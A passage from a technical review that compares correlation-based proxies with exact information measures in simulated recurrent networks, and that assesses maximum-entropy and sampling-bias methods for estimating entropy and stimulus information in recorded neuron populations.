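In the second network, each neuron copies a different neuron, so the three form a ring. Each of the eight states has one successor and one predecessor, so if the states are equally likely at the start, they remain so, and the information is 3 bits. Three of the nine lagged correlations are 1 and the other six are 0, which gives C = √(3/9) = 0.58.

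The third network, which also carries 3 bits, counts in binary from 000 to 111 and starts again. The lowest digit changes at every step, so its correlation with its own next value is −1. The middle digit changes at every second step, so its correlation is 0. The highest digit stays the same on six of the eight steps, so its correlation is 0.5. The correlations between different digits are all zero, so C = √(1.25/9) = 0.37.

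| Network | States visited | Information (bits) | RMS lagged correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All switch together | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Each copies another | 8 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Binary counter | 8 | 3 | 0.37 |

The copying and counting networks have the same information and different values of C. The counter scores lower because the next value of its middle digit depends on two digits jointly, and neither digit alone is any guide to it. (Some networks carry information even though all their lagged correlations are zero.)

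A Boltzmann machine of the kind in the study cannot count, because the middle digit has to change when the lowest digit is 1 and stay the same when it is 0, and no weighted sum of the two digits produces that rule. But strong weights can produce the other two networks, and correlation already ranks those two in the wrong order, with the higher value going to the network that carries less information. If many random networks with weights up to ±10 end up in short cycles in which most neurons change together, that would help explain why the score fell below the chance level of 0.5.

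Another problem is that normalisation hides how much a neuron varies. Suppose one neuron is on 0.1% of the time and another always copies it one step later. The lagged correlation between them is 1, but their mutual information at that lag is only 0.011 bits. For the same reason, a strongly connected network that spends nearly all its time in one state can have large correlations but almost no mutual information.

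The reference value is also less trustworthy at strong weights. *Recurrence Resonance* (Metzner, Schilling and colleagues, 2024) examined a random five-neuron network in runs of 10,000 steps while scaling up all its weights. The information first rose, then fell, and reached zero at the strongest setting because the network stayed in a single state. The paper also reports runs of different lengths for a three-neuron network with the same weights of 10 throughout. Runs shorter than about 9,000 steps gave 2 bits because the network stayed in one cycle of four states, while runs longer than 10,000 steps gave close to 3 bits because rare errors had moved it into its other states as well. At 10,000 steps, the run length in the 2023 comparison, the measured information of a strongly connected network may therefore depend partly on which states it started in and whether it happened to leave them.

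### The networks that carry the most information

Metzner and colleagues also looked for weight matrices that maximise the information, using an evolutionary search that makes random changes to the weights and keeps those that improve the result. The best matrices had a single non-zero weight in each row and each column, so each neuron receives input from exactly one neuron, possibly itself, and sends output to exactly one. The group named these N-rooks networks, after the puzzle of placing N rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The non-zero weights should be large and equal in size, but their signs do not matter.

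The definition of I explains this design. To reach N bits, a network has to visit all 2^N states equally often, and each state has to fully determine the next. Strong weights make the next state certain, and the one-to-one wiring keeps different states from leading to the same one. If two neurons copied the same neuron, they would always agree from the next step on, and half of the states would never occur again. If a neuron had several inputs of similar strength, it would follow the majority, so different input patterns would produce the same output, or the inputs would cancel and its output would be random.

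Since the neurons in an N-rooks network act on separate inputs, both measures have simple formulas. With κ as the probability that a neuron follows its input,

I = N(1 − h(κ)) and C = |2κ − 1| / √N

Among N-rooks networks with the same N, C and the information both rise as the weights grow, so a higher C always means more information. Compared with other networks, though, the best possible N-rooks network has an unremarkable C, which is 0.45 for five neurons and 0.1 for a hundred. That hundred-neuron network carries 100 bits, while a hundred neurons that all switch together have a C of 1 and carry 1 bit.

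Even an ideal N-rooks network does not reach its full information in every recording. The five-neuron example in *Recurrence Resonance* had four separate cycles of eight states each. Without added noise, it stayed in one cycle, and the measured information was 3 bits. Moderate noise occasionally moved it between cycles, which raised the measured value to 4.9 bits. Much stronger noise made the next state unpredictable and lowered the value again.

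Neither I nor C is sensitive to integration. Five neurons that each copy themselves, with no connections between them, are also an N-rooks network. They have an I of 5 bits and a C of 0.45, the same as five neurons that copy each other around a ring. Yet average Φ, by Demichev's formula with a uniform distribution over starting states, is zero for the unconnected neurons and 2 bits for the ring. A good stand-in for the information between successive states could therefore be useless as a stand-in for integrated information.

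### Larger networks and groups of neurons

The group had begun using lagged correlations in this way two years earlier. In *Dynamical Phases and Resonance Phenomena in Information-Processing Recurrent Neural Networks*, Metzner and Krauss (2021) simulated 100 deterministic neurons whose activity could take any value between −1 and 1. They fed the neurons weak random input and mapped C across all combinations of connection density and balance between excitation and inhibition. The map was almost identical to a second one, which showed the mutual information between one neuron at one step and one neuron at the next, averaged over all pairs.

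For the second map, Metzner and Krauss reduced each neuron's activity to whether it was above or below its mean, while C used the full values, so the match was not guaranteed. But both maps average over pairs of neurons, so neither would show information carried by the joint pattern of three or more. A third map, based on only 10 of the neurons, looked similar but also averaged over pairs. The study did not calculate the information between whole network states. In the published version, *Dynamics and Information Import in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Metzner and Krauss suggest that the match may simply mean that their networks lacked higher-order dependencies between successive states, but pairwise measures cannot test this.

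In the same work, C was sometimes high when there was little information. Without external input, it was close to 1 in networks that oscillated and in those that settled at a fixed point. An oscillation between two states carries only 1 bit, and a network that stays exactly at a fixed point carries none. The definition sets the correlation to zero for a perfectly constant neuron, so the high values at fixed points presumably came from tiny remaining changes in activity that normalisation scaled up.

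C is also limited at the low end. Squared correlations cannot cancel, so it stays above zero even for unrelated signals. Metzner and Krauss found a floor of about 0.034, close to the 1/√900 = 0.033 expected from their 900 recorded steps. An ideal hundred-neuron N-rooks network would have a C of 0.1, only about three times this floor.

The 2023 study returned to networks of 100 neurons, this time with Boltzmann machines. Computing the full information was infeasible, so Metzner and colleagues used the information within groups of five neurons as the reference. This is more demanding than comparing pairs, since a group of five can contain joint patterns, but still much easier than the problem they set out to solve. Most of a neuron's input in a large network comes from outside its group, and from within the group that input looks like noise. Dependence within a small group will therefore often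 be weak even if the whole network is highly predictable, and C works best when dependence is weak.

Small groups can also miss most of the information. In a hundred-neuron N-rooks network with random wiring, each neuron has a 5% chance of receiving its one input from its own group of five, so the average group carries 0.25 bits about its own next state. Twenty such groups cover every neuron but together account for only 5 of the network's 100 bits. If C agrees with information measured in small groups, that supports using C for local dependence, but it leaves open whether C can rank large networks by their total information.

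Group size may even affect whether the reference rises or falls. In *Recurrence Resonance*, Metzner and colleagues added increasing noise to a 15-neuron N-rooks network and measured the information within groups of different sizes, using runs of 10,000 steps. In groups of more than 10 neurons, the information rose and then levelled off. In groups of six to eight, it rose to a peak and slowly declined, and in groups of four or fewer, it ended in decline. None of these curves necessarily matches the true curve for the whole network, because 10,000 steps are far too few to sample the transitions between its 32,768 states.

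A more recent test gives a better result for small groups. In *Are cortical microcircuits optimized for information flux?*, Metzner, Ghebleh and colleagues (2026) studied sets of 10 strongly connected excitatory neurons, modelled loosely on a layer of the cerebral cortex. With 10 neurons, they could calculate the full information exactly from a table of 1,024 × 1,024 transition probabilities. They compared it with an indicator based on three groups of three neurons. The indicator adds the average information a group carries about its own next state to the average it carries about another group's next state. They compared the two measures in five networks, varying a constant input to all the neurons in 35 steps.

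The indicator and the full information had an average rank correlation of 0.996 within each network, and they moved in the same direction on 171 of 175 steps (97.7%). Other ways of dividing the neurons into groups worked almost as well. Part of this success comes from the design of the test. Both measures rose to a single peak and then fell as the input changed, so they could disagree only where their peaks did not quite coincide. A series of unrelated random networks, like the one used in 2023, is a harder test. Metzner and colleagues caution that the relationship may not hold for other architectures or for inputs that vary over time. They did not test RMS correlation.

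No later study seems to have compared RMS correlation with the exact information of whole networks larger than the small ones used in 2023. *Organizational Regularities in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses correlations only to describe a network's spontaneous dynamics and measures information processing separately, through performance on tasks.

Mean activity has a role in the 2026 simulations that it could not have in the symmetric networks. The simulated neurons output 0 or 1 and excite each other, so an isolated set tends to get stuck with most neurons on. Mean activity was 0.88 and the three-group indicator averaged 0.031 bits. Metzner and colleagues then let each neuron adjust its own constant input until it was on half the time. This raised the indicator to 0.214 bits, slightly more than they got by searching directly for the inputs that maximised it. Activity near one half makes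 high information possible because it lets each neuron vary as much as it can, but it does not guarantee high information. Unconnected neurons can also be on half the time, and their present state carries no information about the next.

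## Recorded neurons: estimating entropy from firing rates and pairwise correlations

The networks in the last two sections followed known rules, so their state probabilities could be calculated exactly or estimated from simulations of any length. The rules for recorded neurons are unknown, and a large group has far more possible states than a recording can sample. The maximum-entropy model estimates the network's entropy from firing rates and pairwise correlations. If those measurements are accurate, the estimate is never below the true entropy.

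### The maximum-entropy method

The experimenter starts by choosing statistics that the recording determines well, usually the mean activity of every neuron and the second-order moment of every pair. Infinitely many probability distributions agree with these numbers. The maximum-entropy model is the most random of them, and it always has the form

Q(v) = (1/Z) exp( Σ_i h_i v_i + Σ_{i<j} J_ij v_i v_j )

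where h_i is a bias that makes neuron i more or less active, J_ij is a coupling that makes neurons i and j fire together more or less often, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Physicists use the same formula, under the name of the Ising model, for magnets. A computer then adjusts the biases and couplings until the model's means and pairwise moments equal the measured ones. For up to about 20 neurons it can do this by summing over all states, but larger groups require random sampling from the model.

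The pair of neurons from the first section, with means of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, has h = −1.39 for each neuron and J = 2.77. The fit is exact for two neurons but usually inexact for three or more, in which case the model's entropy is too high.

It cannot be too low, provided the measured moments are exact. Let P be the true distribution and H(P) its entropy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to the model,

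D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q) = −Σ P log₂ Q − H(P)

is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The logarithm of Q is a constant plus a weighted sum of the v_i and the products v_i v_j, so its average depends only on the first- and second-order moments. These are the same under P and Q. Averaging −log₂ Q over the true distribution therefore gives the same result as averaging it over the model, which is H(Q). Hence

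D(P‖Q) = H(Q) − H(P) ≥ 0

The model's entropy is an upper bound on the true entropy, and the gap between them is exactly the divergence between the two distributions.

Errors in the measured means and correlations can push the fitted model's entropy below the true entropy, so that it is no longer an upper bound. For example, two independent neurons that are each active half the time have an entropy of 2 bits. If they happen to show a correlation of 0.1 in a short recording, the fitted model has an entropy of 1.993 bits. Such errors can add up over thousands of pairs.

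The same construction works with moments of any order. Let H₁ be the entropy of the model that matches only the mean activities, in which all neurons are independent. Let H₂ be the entropy of the model that also matches the pairwise correlations, and so on up to H_N, the true entropy. Each added constraint lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged. The total drop, H₁ − H_N, is the multi-information, which measures all the dependence among the neurons. Pairwise correlations account for H₁ − H₂ of it, and higher-order structure accounts for the rest, H₂ − H_N. The pairwise share can be anything from 0 to 100%. It can be 0, for example, when one of three neurons signals whether the other two differ.

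### Ten neurons at a time

Schneidman, Berry and colleagues reported an early test on real neurons in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006). They recorded 40 ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output, from a salamander retina exposed to natural movies. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond bins and counted a neuron as active in any bin where it fired. The correlations between pairs of cells were weak, with 90% of the coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Even so, a model of independent neurons failed badly for the population as a whole. Ten of the 40 cells fired in the same bin several times a minute, whereas independent cells with the same firing rates would do so about once in three weeks.

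Schneidman and colleagues fitted pairwise models to 250 groups of 10 cells. Ten cells have only 1,024 states, so about an hour of data was enough to estimate the true entropy directly, with a correction for finite sampling. The pairwise model, with 55 parameters, captured about 90% of the multi-information. The share was similar for other movies and for guinea pig retinas, and above 95% for cortical neurons grown in culture. A model in which cells are correlated only because they respond to the same movie needed about 10,000 parameters and captured less than the pairwise model in 232 of the 250 groups.

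The 90% is a share of the multi-information, which is small compared with the entropy in groups this size. In groups of up to 15 cells, the multi-information grew roughly as N², while the independent entropy H₁ grew in proportion to N. If these trends are extrapolated, the two become equal at about 200 cells. By that trend, firing rates alone overestimate the entropy of 10 cells by about 5% because they leave out correlations. Adding pairwise correlations reduces the error to about 0.5%.

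The N² growth also suggests a shortcut. When correlations are weak, the multi-information is close to the sum of the mutual informations of all the pairs, which gives

H ≈ Σ_i H(v_i) − Σ_{i<j} I(v_i; v_j)

The formula needs no fitting, because every term involves at most two neurons. But it cannot hold for large groups. If H₁ grows as N and the multi-information as N², and the two are equal at 200 cells, the estimated entropy peaks at 100 cells and then falls. Adding a neuron can never reduce a group's entropy, so the trend has to break before the estimate starts to fall. Schneidman and colleagues took the trend as a sign that groups of 200 cells must be very strongly ordered, though they did not expect the entropy to vanish at that size.

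### Why small groups are easy to fit

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, objected that almost nothing can be inferred about large groups of neurons from results on small ones. Their argument is based on how rarely neurons fire. Let δ be the average probability that a neuron is active in a time bin, and N the number of neurons in the group. If Nδ is much smaller than 1, most bins contain no active neurons, a few contain one, and very few contain two. Bins with three or more, the ones that could reveal higher-order structure, hardly ever occur.

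Counting coincidences shows how this changes with the size of the group. Suppose that neurons fire independently with δ = 0.01.

| Neurons | Pairs active together, per bin | Triplets active together, per bin | Triplets per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.00012 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.162 | 0.33 |

The ratio of triplets to pairs is (N − 2)δ/3. Correlations change the counts but not the way they scale, as long as Nδ is small. Roudi and colleagues proved that in this regime

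H₁ − H_N ≈ a N(N − 1) δ²

H₂ − H_N ≈ b N(N − 1)(N − 2) δ³

where a and b depend on the strength of the two- and three-neuron correlations, but not on N or δ. The fraction of the multi-information that pairs miss is therefore

Δ ≈ (b/a)(N − 2) δ

Whatever produced the activity, this fraction is small when Nδ is small (unless the correlations are extreme) and at first grows linearly with N. At larger N it may level off or keep rising towards 1. A researcher cannot tell which from a and b, because the outcome depends on correlations of every order. Finding a small Δ that grows in proportion to N − 2 therefore shows only that the group is small.

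The regime changes at around N = 1/δ neurons. Roudi and colleagues estimated that Nδ was about 0.35 for the 10-cell groups of Schneidman and colleagues, which puts the crossover near 29 cells. Under the linear formula, a missing share of 10% at 10 cells would grow to 48% at 40 cells, but the formula no longer applies at 40 cells because that is beyond the crossover. In two other early studies, Nδ was between 0.06 and 0.4.

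The fitted parameters may also add little in this regime. Roudi and colleagues showed that each coupling is then approximately

J_ij ≈ ln( ⟨v_i v_j⟩ / (⟨v_i⟩⟨v_j⟩) )

which anyone can calculate from one pair without fitting a model. Earlier studies had compared the couplings with Pearson coefficients and found no simple relationship, which seemed to show that the model revealed something new. The relationship was there all along, but with a different normalisation of the covariance.

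Shortening the time bins always reduces δ and makes the pairwise model appear to fit better. But the analysis treats successive bins as independent, which is wrong when the bins are short. Roudi and colleagues calculated that once the bins are much shorter than the correlations in time, ignoring those correlations causes a larger error than ignoring all the correlations between neurons. For neurons firing several times a second with correlations lasting a few hundred milliseconds, a good fit is guaranteed only for groups of about one neuron. These studies also estimate the entropy of a single bin, so they leave out the conditional entropy between successive states, which Demichev's measures require.

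The objection is weaker when correlations are local. If each neuron interacts with only K neighbours, the relevant quantity is Kδ, which stays the same as the group grows, so a small group can be representative. *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models* (Roudi, Aurell and Hertz, 2009) describes recordings of up to 100 retinal cells in which a model with couplings only between adjacent cells missed 1–2% of the multi-information. Those retinas received either no stimulus or white noise, which produces little long-range correlation, whereas natural movies produce more.

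### Groups of a hundred

A direct test with natural movies needs groups well beyond the crossover. In *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013), Tkačik, Marre and colleagues recorded 160 salamander ganglion cells during 297 repeats of a 19-second film of fish and water plants. They fitted models to groups of up to 120 cells. The mean firing probability was 0.036 per bin, so 120 cells give Nδ = 4.3. They describe the interactions as already too strong to count as small perturbations in groups of only 10 cells. This only partly answers Roudi and colleagues, because a group can depart clearly from independence and still contain too few spikes to test the triplets, so the larger groups are better evidence.

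Tkačik and colleagues' pairwise model of 100 cells predicted repeats of the film left out of the fit as accurately as those included, despite having 5,050 parameters. But predictions became worse as groups grew. At 40 cells, the model misjudged the rare bins in which many cells fire together. At 100 cells, its probability for complete silence was wrong by nearly a factor of three. It ranked triplets correctly by the strength of their correlation, but overestimated the positive correlations and missed the clearly negative ones. These errors are small compared with those of the independent model, which is off by orders of magnitude. The near-perfect fit at 10 cells did not last, which justified Roudi and colleagues' warning, but the pairwise model remained a useful description well past the crossover.

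Constraining every triplet correlation among 100 cells would have added about 160,000 parameters. Tkačik and colleagues instead constrained the probability that exactly K cells are active, for every K, which adds only about one parameter per cell. This "K-pairwise" model roughly halved the error in the triplet correlations, although the new constraint contains no information about which cells fire together. Much of the structure that the pairwise model misses is therefore in how many cells are active at once.

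The K-pairwise model also gives a tighter upper bound on entropy, because it satisfies more constraints. Computing that entropy requires the normalizing constant Z, which is normally a sum over all states. Tkačik and colleagues avoided the sum by using the silent state. The model gives each state a probability of e^(−E)/Z, so if E is set to zero for silence, Z is 1 divided by the probability of silence, which can be measured directly from the recording. The entropy in nats is then the average of E plus ln Z. For 120 cells, this and two other methods agreed to within 1%, at 20.0 bits, compared with 120 bits if the neurons were independent and each active half the time.

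No recording can show directly how far the true entropy lies below 20 bits, but the frequency with which states repeat gives a crude lower bound. Two randomly chosen moments had the same state across all 160 cells with a probability of 0.044, and the entropy of any distribution is at least −log₂ of this probability, or 4.5 bits here. The lower bound for a group of 120 cannot be larger. The upper and lower bounds are therefore too far apart for the model's entropy to count as an approximation in the strict sense of the first section. For 10 cells, the model's entropy is an approximation in practice, because it can be compared with the true entropy.

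### What pairs leave out

Two studies from November 2026 measured the missing structure in more detail. Hegade (2026), in *Higher-order interactions renormalize the thermodynamic signature of neural population codes*, used the salamander recording and a similar one from a marmoset monkey. For groups of up to 20 cells, Hegade fitted a pairwise model and a third-order model, which has a separate coupling for each triplet. Twenty cells have 1,140 triplets and 1,048,576 states, and the computer could still sum over all the states.

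The triplets improved predictions on held-out data at every group size. At 20 salamander cells, the average log probability per bin rose by 0.031 nats, or 0.045 bits. The triplets lower the entropy bound by roughly the same amount, because the average of −log₂ Q over the data equals the model's entropy when the moments match. This is about 1% of the 4.5 bits of entropy that 20 independent cells would have if each fired with probability 0.036. If correlations remove a tenth of the independent entropy at this size, as the trend reported by Schneidman and colleagues suggests, the triplets account for very roughly a tenth of the multi-information, which is close to the share that pairs missed in groups of 10.

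Adding triplets changed other properties of the model more, including its specific heat. To calculate this, physicists raise all the probabilities of a fitted model to the power 1/T, as if changing its temperature. They then find the variance of the surprise of its states, −ln Q, at each T, and divide it by T² and the number of neurons, N. Pairwise models of neurons have a peak in specific heat that grows with N and moves towards T = 1, which is the fitted model itself. Some researchers read this as evidence that the brain operates near a critical point, a boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour. Adding triplets lowered the peak in the salamander recording and raised it in the marmoset recording. When the marmoset data were divided into bins half as long, adding triplets lowered the peak there too, so the difference was not a fixed property of the species.

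Most of the change in the specific heat peak came from how many cells fire together, but the gain in prediction came mainly from which cells fire together. A model can therefore estimate entropy well and still give a misleading specific heat. Under white noise, the triplets improved prediction very little, by at most 0.001 natural units per bin, consistent with the success of nearest-neighbour models under similar conditions.

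Morales, Marchal and Shimazaki (2026), in *Curved geometry of collective neural activity across the mouse brain*, drew 2,271 random groups of 30 neurons from recordings of spontaneous activity in 39 regions of the mouse brain. A pairwise model that matches every mean and covariance also matches the mean and variance of the number of active neurons, but it need not match the third cumulant, which measures how lopsided that number's distribution is. In 87% of the groups the third cumulant was lower than the pairwise model predicted, so triplets fired together less than expected from the pairs. The median difference was negative in 37 of the 39 regions, though it was significant in only 10 after correction for multiple testing.

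This result agrees with Tkačik and colleagues' finding that pairwise models overestimate positive triplet correlations, but it depends partly on the width of the time bins. The median was negative in only 16 regions with 5-millisecond bins and in 38 with 40-millisecond bins.

Morales and colleagues also fitted a model with one extra parameter, called curvature, which adds interactions of every order at once. The estimates were mostly negative, most strongly in visual regions, and closer to zero in frontal regions and the midbrain. Curvature is hard to detect because changes in the biases and couplings can produce most of the same effects. In simulated groups of 30 neurons, only 0.4–2.3% of the statistical information about curvature remained once the biases and couplings were free to vary. Two populations can therefore differ in their higher-order structure and be almost indistinguishable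 under a pairwise model. The third cumulant shows that the entropy gap H₂ − H_N is nonzero in these regions, but Morales and colleagues did not measure its size in bits.

Higher-order structure in the data can arise without a mechanism that links three neurons directly. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) distinguishes a system's mechanism from its statistical behaviour, and points out that a hidden input shared by several units can create irreducible dependence among them even when it affects each one separately. In Hegade's simulations, for example, artificial neurons with one shared input and no triplet couplings shifted the specific-heat peak in the same direction as the salamander triplets did.

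### Thousands of neurons, two numbers

Recordings now include thousands of neurons, far too many for an exact pairwise fit. In *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, Carcamo and Lynn (2026) described each of 146 recordings from mice with only two numbers. The recordings came mostly from the visual cortex and thalamus, and each contained about 1,000 to 10,000 neurons.

Carcamo and Lynn write x_i = 1 for an active neuron and −1 for a quiet one. Their two numbers are the mean activity m, averaged over all neurons, and the correlation strength

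χ = (1/N) Σ_ij ( ⟨x_i x_j⟩ − ⟨x_i⟩⟨x_j⟩ )

which is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by N. The maximum-entropy model that matches them is

Q(x) = (1/Z) exp( h Σ_i x_i + (λ/2N)(Σ_i x_i)² )

All neurons have the same bias h and the same coupling strength λ. A state's probability then depends only on how many neurons are active, so the computer sums over N + 1 counts instead of 2^N states.

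The recordings differed considerably in mean activity, and their correlation strengths spanned nearly two orders of magnitude. Yet every fitted model had a bias h very close to 0 and a coupling λ of at least 1. In an infinitely large network, the critical points are those with h = 0 and λ ≥ 1.

When λ is above 1, the model population has two preferred activity levels, m₀ (mostly active) and −m₀ (mostly quiet). Fluctuations around a single level can produce only a limited χ, and all 146 recordings exceed that limit, so the model can match their large correlations only by switching between the two levels. The bias h sets how much time it spends at each. Because h acts on all N neurons, its total effect is proportional to Nh, and in a population of thousands a tiny h is enough to hold the model almost entirely at one level. Every mixture of the two levels, and so a wide range of values of m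 and χ, therefore requires h to be very close to zero.

Carcamo and Lynn derived approximate formulas for the parameters, which become accurate above roughly 100 neurons:

m₀ = √(m² + χ/N)

h = artanh(m/m₀) / (N m₀)

λ = artanh(m₀) / m₀

The next table applies these formulas to three invented recordings of 1,700 neurons. The last column gives the bias the model would need if the neurons had the same mean activity but were independent.

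| Neurons active | χ | h | λ | h if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | −0.0027 | 2.03 | −1.95 |
| 2% | 10 | −0.0020 | 2.06 | −1.95 |
| 10% | 10 | −0.0022 | 1.38 | −1.10 |

A tenfold increase in correlation strength barely changes either parameter. Because m₀ approaches |m| as N grows, the coupling λ depends almost entirely on the neurons' mean activity, even though it looks like a measure of how strongly they interact. The model retains information about correlation only in the third or fourth decimal place of h.

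The fitted parameters are therefore very misleading when read as properties of the brain. The model places almost any large population with correlations of this size close to the critical line, so being close to it is not evidence that the brain tunes itself to a critical point. The distance from the line also shrinks as the experimenter records more neurons, even if m and χ stay the same. Two recordings with nearly identical parameters may have very different statistics. Carcamo and Lynn draw the first of these conclusions themselves, and add that a brain can show signs of criticality without being critical.

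The parameters can also describe behaviour that there is no reason to expect. In the second row of the table, the model's correlation strength comes from the 0.16% of the time it is at the upper level, with 98% of the neurons active at once. With 10-millisecond bins, as in the electrical recordings, that would happen about once every six seconds. Carcamo and Lynn acknowledge that the model fails to capture many features of neural activity.

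The model still gives a valid upper bound on entropy, but not a very informative one. For 1,700 neurons that are active 2% of the time, mean activity alone gives a bound of about 240 bits. Adding a χ of 10 lowers it to about 226 bits. The model also ignores differences in firing rate between neurons, which are easy to measure. Including them would lower the bound further.

### The entropy of one neuron given the others

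The maximum-entropy method can also estimate the conditional entropy of one neuron given others. Lynn (2025), in *Simple low-dimensional computations explain variability in neuronal activity*, matched each neuron's firing rate and how often it was active together with each of a set of "input" neurons. The most random rule that agrees with these numbers is

P(y = 1 | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), with u = b + Σ_i w_i x_i

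This is the response rule of the Boltzmann machines in the last section, fitted to data. Each input contributes separately to u, and Lynn calls these contributions direct dependencies. The conditional entropy under this rule is an upper bound on the true one, for the same reason as before. The neuron's total entropy minus this bound is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information between the neuron and its inputs.

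Recordings do not show which neurons are connected, so Lynn's algorithm selected the inputs, at each step adding the neuron that most reduced the remaining entropy. It stopped when the model could also predict the output neuron's joint activity with the neurons that had not been selected.

| Recording | Neurons recorded | Median number of inputs | Entropy explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | over 90% |
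| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 128 | 5 | 62% |

For the mouse neurons, this result is better than any bound on a whole population's entropy because it bounds the mutual information from below, and the neuron's total entropy bounds it from above. The upper bound holds because conditional entropy cannot be negative. If direct dependencies explain 90% of the neuron's entropy, the true mutual information is between 90% and 100% of that entropy. This makes the estimate an approximation rather than a proxy by the first section's standard, and it requires only means and pairwise moments between the output and its inputs.

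The bound again assumes that the means and pairwise correlations are accurate. In the hippocampal recording, the median neuron is active in only about 900 of 70,338 time bins, and a model with more than 200 selected inputs can fit some of the noise. Lynn's stopping rule is meant to limit this overfitting. The model also predicts each neuron's activity from other neurons in the same time bin, so the result concerns how well neurons predict each other, not how well past activity predicts future activity.

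Lynn also concluded that most neurons perform simple computations, with little interaction between their inputs. In the hippocampus, the same models predicted 99.85% of the sampled joint activity rates of an output and two inputs to within experimental error, although they had not been fitted to those rates. Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, accept the predictions but reject inferring the mechanism from them.

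Safaai and Sabatini argue that the explained entropy is an average over the input states that happened to occur. Suppose a neuron responds when exactly one of two inputs is active. No weighted sum of the inputs can produce this rule, as with the binary counter in the last section. But if both inputs are almost never active together, the rule looks nearly the same in the recording as "at least one is active", which a weighted sum can easily produce. They simulated a neuron with four such pairs of inputs, in which both members of a pair were active in 0.5% of bins. The direct model captured 91% of the information available from the inputs. When all input states were equally common, it captured almost none, although the neuron's rule had not changed.

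They then applied this test to the hippocampal data that Lynn had used. They picked 776 combinations of an output and three inputs for which all eight input states had occurred often enough to estimate the response to each. Direct dependencies accounted for a median of 75% of the explainable entropy when the states were weighted by how often they occurred, and 46% when all eight were weighted equally. In 674 combinations, direct dependencies accounted for at least half under the observed weights, but in 324 of these they fell below half under equal weights. None of 13,480 simulated combinations with purely additive responses showed this drop, which rules out noise as the explanation.

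These numbers do not show that half of hippocampal neurons combine their inputs in complex ways, because Safaai and Sabatini acknowledge that they chose combinations in which the effect was likely to appear. A control without that selection gave an even higher proportion, 259 of 350, but it too covered only well-sampled inputs and combinations that had looked direct at first. In the visual cortex, where the data allowed only two inputs at a time, more than half of the combinations remained above the threshold. Equal weighting is also a severe test, because it counts states that the brain rarely enters as much as common ones. A milder reweighting, which kept each input's firing rate but removed the correlations between inputs, lowered the hippocampal median only to 68%.

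The critique does not undermine Lynn's entropy estimates as descriptions of the recorded conditions. Conditional entropy is an average over the states that occur, so a wrong rule for states that almost never occur hardly affects it. The estimates may fail under a new stimulus, or in any calculation that changes how common the states are. Average Φ, as Balduzzi and Tononi define it, makes such a change by treating all earlier states as equally likely. To estimate it, a model fitted to spontaneous activity would have to be right about the combinations of active neurons that are rarest in the recording.

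## Sensory neurons: information about a stimulus from rates and correlations

The entropy of a population measures how varied its activity is, whatever the cause. Researchers who study the senses usually want to know how much of that variety depends on what the animal sees or hears. In a typical experiment, they show a retina the same short film dozens of times while recording many cells. The information that the cells carry about the film is

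I = H(response) − H(response | stimulus)

The first term, the total entropy, measures how varied the responses are over the whole film. The second, the noise entropy, measures how much the response to a single moment varies between showings, averaged over all moments. If the cells respond identically at every showing, the noise entropy is zero and the information equals the total entropy. If the film has no effect on the cells, the two entropies are equal and the information is zero.

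### Why scarce data inflate the information

A short recording misses rare responses, so an entropy calculated from the observed frequencies tends to be too low. The error is larger for the noise entropy, because each of its distributions comes only from the repeats of one moment, while the total entropy uses the whole recording. As *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve* points out, the difference between the two entropies is therefore too high. In the extreme case, an experimenter who shows the film only once sees a single response to each moment, estimates the noise entropy as zero, and attributes all the cells' variability to the film.

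*The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples* (Treves and Panzeri, 1995) calculated the average size of this error. The leading term, in the form given by *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026), is about (R − 1)/(2T) nats for R possible responses, T repeats of each stimulus and many stimuli. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) Five on-off neurons have 32 possible responses, so 100 repeats leave about 0.22 bits of spurious information per time bin. For ten neurons the formula gives 7.4 bits, although it is no longer accurate at that point. By comparison, ten retinal cells that each carry 10 bits per second transmit only 1.5 bits in a 15-millisecond bin.

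Corrections help, but they still require many repeats of each stimulus. Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, recommended combining a shuffling procedure with one of several standard corrections. They found the result unbiased even when the number of repeats per stimulus only matched the number of possible responses. Ten neurons would still need about 1,000 repeats and 20 neurons about a million, while the rat retina recordings described below had between 54 and 120.

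### Stimulus correlations and noise correlations

Two cells may fire together for two reasons. If both respond to light in the same place, the film drives them up and down together, which produces a stimulus correlation. If they also share an input that fluctuates between showings, they fire together more often than the film explains, which produces a noise correlation. The covariance splits accordingly:

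c_ij = c_ij^stim + ⟨c_ij^noise(s)⟩

Here c_ij^stim is the covariance of the two cells' average responses across stimuli, c_ij^noise(s) is the covariance of their responses across repeats of stimulus s, and the brackets denote an average over stimuli. Pairing one cell's response with the other's from a different repeat of the same stimulus removes the noise covariance but preserves the stimulus covariance.

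Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, worked out how stimulus and noise correlations interact. Their exact formula for two neurons with graded Gaussian responses gives the pair's information as the information in the sum of their responses plus the information in the difference. The table applies this formula to a case where the stimulus-driven part and the noise each have a variance of 1 and the stimulus correlation is 0.5.

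| Noise correlation | Information in the sum (bits) | Information in the difference (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.826 | 0.235 | 1.061 |
| 0 | 0.661 | 0.292 | 0.953 |
| 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.350 | 0.935 |
| 0.6 | 0.477 | 0.585 | 1.062 |
| 0.9 | 0.420 | 1.292 | 1.712 |

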